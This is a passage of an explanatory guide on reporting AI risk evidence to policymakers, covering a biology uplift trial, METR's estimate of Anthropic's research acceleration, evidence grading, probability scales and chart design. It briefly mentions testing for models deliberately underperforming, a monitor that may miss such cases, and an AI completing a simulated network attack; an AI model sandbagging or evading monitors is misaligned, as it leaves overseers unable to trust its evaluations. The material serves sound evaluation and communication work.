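The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. It is much stronger evidence against the 4.7-fold advantage on paper carrying over to the finished work, which would have meant about 19 successes instead of four. It would therefore be wrong to summarize the evidence as either "AI made no difference" or "AI makes novices nearly five times as likely to succeed."

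Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is useful, but they chose the analysis after the trial, and the figure describes a single task rather than the whole sequence. For the core sequence, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw counts slightly favoured the internet group, because it also drew on the other results.

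Two other findings are easy to overstate. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. These steps are not independent, because the same people pass through them in sequence and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be. An analysis of how far each person got put the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The second finding concerns the cell culture task, where the AI group did better by 69% to 55% (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant, at 80% to 63%. An author should prefer the first comparison, because leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

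The trial is weaker evidence about newer models, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Safety classifiers were off, so they don't explain the low success rate. Some failures came from the models' wrong answers, which should be less common with better models. Others probably came from a lack of practical skill, which written advice may do less to fix. The benefit has probably grown since 2025, but the trial can't show by how much, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

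A trial with current models would change the judgement most. If the success rate without AI were again 6.6%, the trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in 2025, to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Preregistering progress through intermediate steps as the main outcome would be cheaper, but the result would be less direct.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

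In the AI research case, the chain runs from staff using AI, to more output per person, to faster research, to models that improve faster. METR had evidence about each step. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

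The largest reported increases are in output. Anthropic said in June that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By comparison, the pace of model improvement had only about doubled.

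These figures need not contradict each other. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be about twice as fast. But the 12-fold figure is also doubtful. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A separate METR survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR was sceptical even of that.

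METR gave more weight to Anthropic's capabilities index, which had put growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval (1.5 to 2.8) accounts for chance error but not for the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

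Most of the METR staff on the project reached the overall judgement, about 2 times with a range of 1.3 to 3, after weighing the index against everything else they had seen. No formula produced it, so an author should present it as expert judgement.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. Writing that "AI has doubled the pace of research" therefore slightly overstates METR's central estimate.

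### Anthropic's own figures and the redactions

Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's 1.9. Anthropic reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. The three figures don't establish that the acceleration increased within weeks, because 1.5 is a lower bound, the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the unreleased models, and all three fit inside METR's interval. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures also don't independently confirm each other, because both depend on Anthropic's benchmark data.

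The August risk report is a more serious case, because its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The public wording is literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it hides how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

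METR's report has a similar limitation, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it heavily. METR could still say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

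His reason is plausible, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence any easier to weigh. An author can cite the 1.9 as a measurement on data the company supplied, and the 80% as METR's informed guess. METR also saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but that finding deserves less weight because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A government, unlike other readers, can ask Anthropic for the full version. thezvi puts its length at about 100 pages and supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

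### Measurement trees

Formal methods can make this kind of weighing easier to inspect. NIST (2025) tried a *measurement tree* in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a pilot evaluation of chatbots. Each chatbot went through fixed-prompt tests, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used it for ordinary purposes. Annotators judged the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. The tree turns the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 and combines them, level by level, into one score at the top.

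A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its top-level score was 6.30, whereas averaging the three would have given 4.16. The published numbers for all three example chatbots fit the same pattern, with scores averaged at the lower levels and the highest of the three test scores used at the top.

Taking the highest score is cautious, because two reassuring tests can't dilute a worrying one. But the meal planner's overall score came from a script of eight prompts, and the tree attached no margin of error to it. NIST plans to add weights and uncertainty. The rule also wouldn't suit a harm that needs several steps in a row. In the biology case, the troubleshooting score would determine the overall score, and the laboratory trial would have no influence. The main benefit of a tree is that readers can trace the overall score to the tests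 that produced it and object to the rule.

### Grades of evidence

Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs of unpublished studies. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

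Under this system, the trial by Hong and colleagues would start with a rating of high. Nine successes in total is very few, so a reviewer would probably lower the rating to moderate for a claim about mid-2025 models. For a claim about late-2026 models, the reviewer would lower it again, to low, because participants used older models. The link AISI found between using the model more and succeeding more would start at low.

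Reviewers designed GRADE for treatments that stay the same from one study to the next, but an AI model may be out of date before a trial of it is published. GRADE also has no natural place for tests in which a model works alone, which make up most of the evidence in AI reports. A grade describes confidence in an estimate, not the size of the danger, so authors have to make sure that ministers don't read "low certainty" as "low risk".

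### Ruling a capability in or out

One genuine success can show that a model has a capability, but concluding that it lacks the capability requires strong elicitation, tests of every plausible route to the harm, and enough statistical power to detect an effect large enough to matter.

The biology trial shows that a negative result can be weak evidence. Suppose an official considered only two possibilities, that AI doubled a novice's odds of success or that it had no effect, and thought them equally likely. With 36% power, the trial would find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the official's probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. If the alternative to no effect were a 4.7-fold increase instead, the same result should lower its probability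 from 50% to below 10%.

Whether extra safeguards are required then depends on where the wording of a safety threshold places the burden of proof. One policy might require them once someone has shown that a model doubles a novice's odds, while another might require them until someone has ruled this out. This trial neither showed nor ruled out a doubling, so on this evidence alone, the mid-2025 models would need extra safeguards only under the second policy.

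Companies have used the second kind of rule. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two sets it had put into use by then. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. That conclusion reflected the limits of the tests as well as the model's abilities, so a headline saying the model "can help build a bioweapon" would have overstated the finding.

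Anthropic also said that it had "ruled out" a need for the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had originally promised to define ASL-4, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. By May 2025, its policy contained high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. Readers therefore had only a general description of what Anthropic claimed to have ruled out, and could not tell which test result would have counted against the claim.

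Saturated tests cause the opposite problem. LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread whose writer complained that a system card with AI research tests all close to saturation gave very little evidence against imminent, dramatic acceleration. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a company can't rule out much for any of them, so the phrase "cannot rule out" stops distinguishing one model from the next. Report authors who find it in a system card should ask the company which result would have let it rule the capability out, and whether it ran a test that could have produced that result.

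## Writing for specialists and for policymakers

A minister may read only the summary of a report, while a specialist may go straight to the appendix. The author therefore has to write the same finding at several lengths. Each shorter version drops some detail, and the author has to decide which conditions to keep so that readers don't draw the wrong conclusion.

### Tracing the eight-month claim

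In its Trends Report, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. People could also learn about the results from a news release, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK government's factsheet, or from a blog post, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The claim differs from place to place:

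| Place | The claim | Upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the executive summary | Performance in some areas doubles every eight months | No |
| Cyber paragraph of the summary | The length of cyber tasks that models complete unassisted doubles roughly every eight months | No |
| Main text | The doubling time is roughly eight months, "as an estimated upper bound" | Yes |
| News release | The duration of some cyber tasks roughly doubles every eight months | No |
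| Factsheet | No doubling time and no test results | – |
| Blog post | No doubling time, but a warning that trends may not continue | – |

If the summary left out the bound, readers would take eight months as the best estimate and might plan for slower progress than actually occurs. But readers could easily mistake "upper bound" for a limit on the speed of progress, so "or faster" is clearer.

The opening sentence has a different fault, which is that most of AISI's tests measure success rates, and these can't keep doubling. A 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks would reach 100% after one eight-month doubling and couldn't rise further.

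The main text doesn't give readers the numbers they need to check the claim that task lengths double every eight months. AISI gives task lengths of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. Growth from ten minutes to an hour in about 28 months would mean doubling every 11 months. The figures are consistent with the faster rate because the first length was below ten minutes and the second above an hour, but printing the two fitted values would have prevented the apparent mismatch. The same report also uses eight months as an upper bound on how far open models trail closed ones, so an official who remembers only the number could attach it to the wrong claim.

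Other findings also changed in the news release. AISI wrote that expert-level cyber tasks typically need over ten years of experience. The government changed this to "up to 10 years", turning a minimum into a maximum. AISI had found no sign of models deliberately underperforming without being told to, and warned that its monitor might miss some cases. The government made the much stronger claim that "no models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". To its credit, the government also stated that the results were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

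Errors like these are easy to make when a press officer shortens a text that someone else has already shortened. The person who did the analysis should check every version, including the news release, against the technical text.

### One finding in five layers

AISI's summary sentence about cyber tasks has 26 words. This 24-word version keeps the "at least" and adds the success rate and the period: "Since early 2023, the length of cyber task that AI completes half the time in our tests has doubled at least every eight months." The past tense makes readers less likely to take the trend as a forecast. The sentence doesn't define "length", so the next one should explain that it means the time a human expert would need.

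The same finding could appear in the full report like this:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | AI can complete much longer cyber tasks than in 2023 |
| Summary | The 24-word sentence, followed by the meaning of "length" |
| Figure | Title: "Length of cyber task that AI completes half the time". Note inside the image: "Length is experts' estimate of human working time. True growth may be faster." |
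| Technical text | The fitted equation, the start date, the token budget, the interval for the slope and the reason for calling it an upper bound |
| Appendix | Results for each model and task, the source of each human time, and the fit with other start dates |

The headline can omit the conditions because its claim is weaker and would still be true if the doubling time were six months or ten. AISI doesn't explain in the main text why eight months is an upper bound, though a specialist would look for the reason there. For agentic tests, the appendix should also let readers trace a score to the runs that produced it. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

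### How readers interpret words for probability

Summaries often replace numbers with words such as "likely". The best-known experiments on such words use reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC defines each term numerically. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC and asked what probabilities the authors had meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each probability term. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they had the table. Putting the range in the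 sentence brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

The error can affect a decision. If an author writes "very likely" to mean 95% but a minister understands 70%, the minister sees a 30% chance that the claim is wrong, six times the author's 5%. Most participants in these studies were members of the public, and officials who use a fixed scale every week may do better. But there is little reason to leave out the range, since adding "(90–100%)" after the words takes so little space.

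### What ranges do to trust

Authors sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting the numbers. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as unemployment, immigration or global warming. Different groups saw the number alone, with a range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

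People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range is therefore better when the author has one. "Between 31% and 83%" is also more useful to readers than "there is some uncertainty", which could describe almost any result.

The experiments mostly concerned official facts about the present, and AI estimates can be much less certain. A time horizon with an interval of 5 to 66 hours might reduce trust more than a typical range for unemployment would. Some loss of trust would then be appropriate, because the estimate is poor.

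### The IPCC scale and the UK intelligence yardstick

British intelligence analysts use their own scale, the probability yardstick, which differs from the IPCC's even where the words are the same:

| IPCC term | Probability | UK yardstick term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
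| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The UK yardstick has gaps between its ranges, which discourages analysts from arguing over whether a probability is 76% or 78%. An event with a 60% probability is "likely" on the UK scale but not on the IPCC's. A report for British ministers should use the yardstick, because ministers already see it in intelligence assessments, and should give the probabilities as numbers too.

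Both systems separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how strong and how consistent the evidence is. UK analysts can rate their confidence as low, moderate or high. AI reports could do the same. In its letter to the Prime Minister, AISI wrote that capabilities "could" outpace human control, and that it remained "highly uncertain". "Could" might mean 5% or 50%, and the uncertainty might come from thin evidence or disagreement among staff. The Prime Minister would learn much more from "a realistic possibility (40–50%) by 2030, with low confidence because no test measures this directly", if that were AISI's view.

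AI reports need an extra rule because they contain success rates as well as the author's probability judgements. "The model has a 40% chance of completing the attack" describes how often the model succeeds, while "there is a 40% chance that the model can complete the attack" describes the author's uncertainty about whether it can succeed at all. Authors should use the probability scale only for their own judgements and give success rates as counts, such as "in four of ten attempts".

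The author also needs a reason for choosing 40% rather than 20%. A scale makes a judgement easier to read and to score later, but it doesn't improve the judgement.

### Designing figures that readers can interpret

A line showing the best score so far can rise even when models aren't improving. Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally capable models, and each score has a chance error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3 points above the models' true level, and the line will have risen to that score as results came in. Showing every model as a faint point behind the line lets readers see how many scored below the record.

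Log scales are harder for general readers to understand. Lee lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary axis 12 centimetres tall, the first two would be less than 1 millimetre and about 7 millimetres from the bottom, so progress would seem to have started very recently. On a log axis, the step from 4 to 40 minutes is about four-fifths as tall as the step from 40 minutes to 12 hours, so progress looks steady. A log axis suits a chart showing a rate of growth, but the chart should include a note such as "each line is ten times the one below".

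Error bars need to be visible and labeled with what they cover. Lee points out that readers of METR's web page had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 to see its interval of 5 to 66 hours. Readers can't hover over a dot in a printed briefing or a screenshot.

An "up to" claim gives the best result without showing what is typical. AISI states in its summary that AI systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The main text includes the more informative finding that every frontier model AISI was then testing beat the experts. A better summary would be: "Every frontier model we now test beats human experts on written troubleshooting questions. The best model scores about 83%, compared with 44% for the experts."

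Averages can hide which tasks a system is good at. The success rate of OpenAI's research agents, for example, ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work. Medians can also hide large differences between users. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A row of dots, one for each kind of task or user, would show the spread in no more space than a bar chart of averages.

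### The time horizon chart

METR's chart is probably the most widely misread figure in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said METR's time horizons had reached audiences far beyond Silicon Valley. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped spur campaigns to slow AI development, including by Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate, unlike the physical measurements in the curve of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, to which some commentators have compared it.

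METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warned at the start that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between its results and real-world impact was unclear. But people mostly shared its graph without the text. Witkin describes screenshots circulating endlessly on X, and quotes METR's list of five ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a program can score every task, and no task involves working or competing with other agents.

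Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of the tasks, measured in human time. If Lewis is right that benchmark scores show only which model is better and not by how much, no chart could support "twice as good".

Other readers treat the chart as a forecast about jobs or even human extinction. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains that the chart measures neither how many jobs AI can replace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx, who told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an influential forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's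 task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Much of that gap may come from different ways of measuring human time, but the gap is still a good reason to mark clearly where the data end and a projection begins.

In November 2026, MIT Technology Review attributed the misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures, according to Newsroom America. It reported that the central question was how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work that is harder to judge. The results of METR's new tests are mixed. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Even a short summary needs to include both findings, because a headline based only on the first would suggest that AI is no good at such work,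 and one based only on the second would suggest that it is catching up fast.

Newsroom America's summary also contains a small error. It gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is a later estimate; METR's 2025 paper gave about seven. A report should always give a doubling time's date and the period it covers, because readers will otherwise assume it comes from whichever version of the chart they know.

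Ministers would get more direct answers from a figure that showed the success rate at each task length alongside the time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend. An official who saw Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 71% success rate on one-hour tasks could ask whether that is good enough for a particular use. According to one response to Marcus' post on the chart, even a 50% success rate can transform research when a person checks the output.

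The figure should also distinguish well-supported estimates from weak ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. Hollow dots for models whose estimates depend heavily on such tasks would show the difference even in a screenshot.

### How the International AI Safety Report presents disagreement

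The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, has to describe limited evidence to many governments. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. It sets out what is known about each risk, identifies gaps in the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late.

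Where experts disagree, the report describes the competing views. It explains that some economists expect new jobs to replace those that are lost, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. It treats a slowdown, continued growth at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030. This approach is honest and may be the most that such a varied group could agree on.

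A range of plausible outcomes is less helpful to a minister deciding what to fund. Suppose a cyber defence programme costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of losses, but only if AI progress accelerates. The programme is worth funding if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. "Plausible" could mean 3% or 30%, so the minister can't tell whether the evidence supports funding it. The range is more useful for finding measures that make sense in every case, such as better incident reporting, and for spotting plans that would fail in one of them.

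A national institute could ask its experts for probabilities and publish all the answers. If five experts say 5% and five say 45%, the average is 25%, which none of them believes. Plotting each answer as a dot on a line would show a minister that there are two camps, and the text could explain what they disagree about.

### What to disclose and what to withhold

A reader can judge a finding only by knowing how evaluators produced it and who could influence the wording. Some details are dangerous or confidential, but the author can nearly always publish something in their place:

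| Subject | Disclose | May withhold | Publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Conditions of testing, number of tasks and attempts, grading, exclusions | Test questions that could leak into training data | A few retired or sample questions |
| Conflicts of interest | Funding, free computing, shares and recent employment | Nothing that could affect a reader's trust | – |
| Developer review | Who saw the draft, and whether they could change or block it | The company's confidential data | The subjects removed, and whether any conclusion depends on them |
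| Model names | Name and checkpoint | Names covered by an access agreement | One fixed code for each model throughout the report |
| Hazardous details | The kind of task, the score and the experts' qualifications | Working exploits, laboratory protocols and ways around safeguards | A statement by an independent reviewer who has seen them |

METR's case shows why reports should describe conflicts of interest in detail rather than only state whether they exist. According to The Indian Express, METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. The credits make independent tests affordable, but they also give METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. If an author discloses them, readers can decide how much this matters.

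Developer review can usefully catch factual errors or remove trade secrets. But a right to block publication is very different from a right to comment, and redactions can leave readers relying almost entirely on what the evaluator says, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

AISI has a stronger case for withholding its methods for high-risk tasks than for leaving the models in the Trends Report unnamed. With fixed codes such as "Model 7", readers could have followed one system from chart to chart without learning who developed it, although specialists might guess some names from the release dates. Ministers and cleared officials should receive the real names in a separate annex.

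### STREAM and the EU Code of Practice

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard for what companies should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations of their own models. For each test, a report should explain how the test relates to a threat, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the result affected the company's judgement. The standard includes a three-page template and is meant to let outsiders see whether a published report contains enough detail to judge the evaluation.

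Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

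STREAM has better questions than the Code for a technical appendix, but a company can ignore them, and a fully documented test may still be a bad one. The Code gives a regulator more of the reasoning that connects evidence to a decision, but most outsiders can't check that reasoning. A government report could use STREAM's questions for each test and adopt the Code's requirement to explain why the evidence justifies the conclusion.

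A report that waits for a model's release also comes late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The EU Code and new laws in California and New York all address risks from internal use. A policy report should therefore give both the release date and, if known, the date when the company began using the model internally.

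### A checklist and four model paragraphs

Before publication, the author should check that:

1. The summary contains every condition that would change a decision.
2. Each number in the summary, figures and news release matches the technical text.
3. "At least", "at most" and "up to" point the right way.
4. Words for probability have numbers beside them, and confidence has a reason.
5. Every figure still makes sense as a screenshot, without its caption.
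6. Each record or maximum appears with a typical result.
7. Readers can find out who paid, who reviewed the draft and what is missing.
8. A person outside the team can read the summary and correctly explain what the evidence does not establish.

The following paragraphs present one finding for four audiences. The results come from AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but the wording and the appendices are invented.

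For a minister:

> An AI system completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help in six of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so we have low confidence about how the system would do against a protected company. We recommend that departments check now whether they would detect an attack of this kind.

For an official who advises the minister:

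> Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs (95% interval 31% to 83%). An earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The later version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before. A test with active defenders would do the most to change our assessment.

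For a specialist:

> The later checkpoint completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a range with no active defenders, in 6 of 10 runs (Wilson 95% interval 31% to 83%). The interval covers only variation between runs on this range and does not cover variation between networks. The earlier checkpoint completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs (p = 0.37 for the difference, Fisher's exact test). Appendix B lists the checkpoint, scaffold, token budget and safeguards, and Appendix C describes the transcript review.

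For journalists:

> In a government test, an AI system completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network. The test does not show how often the system could break into a real company with security staff.
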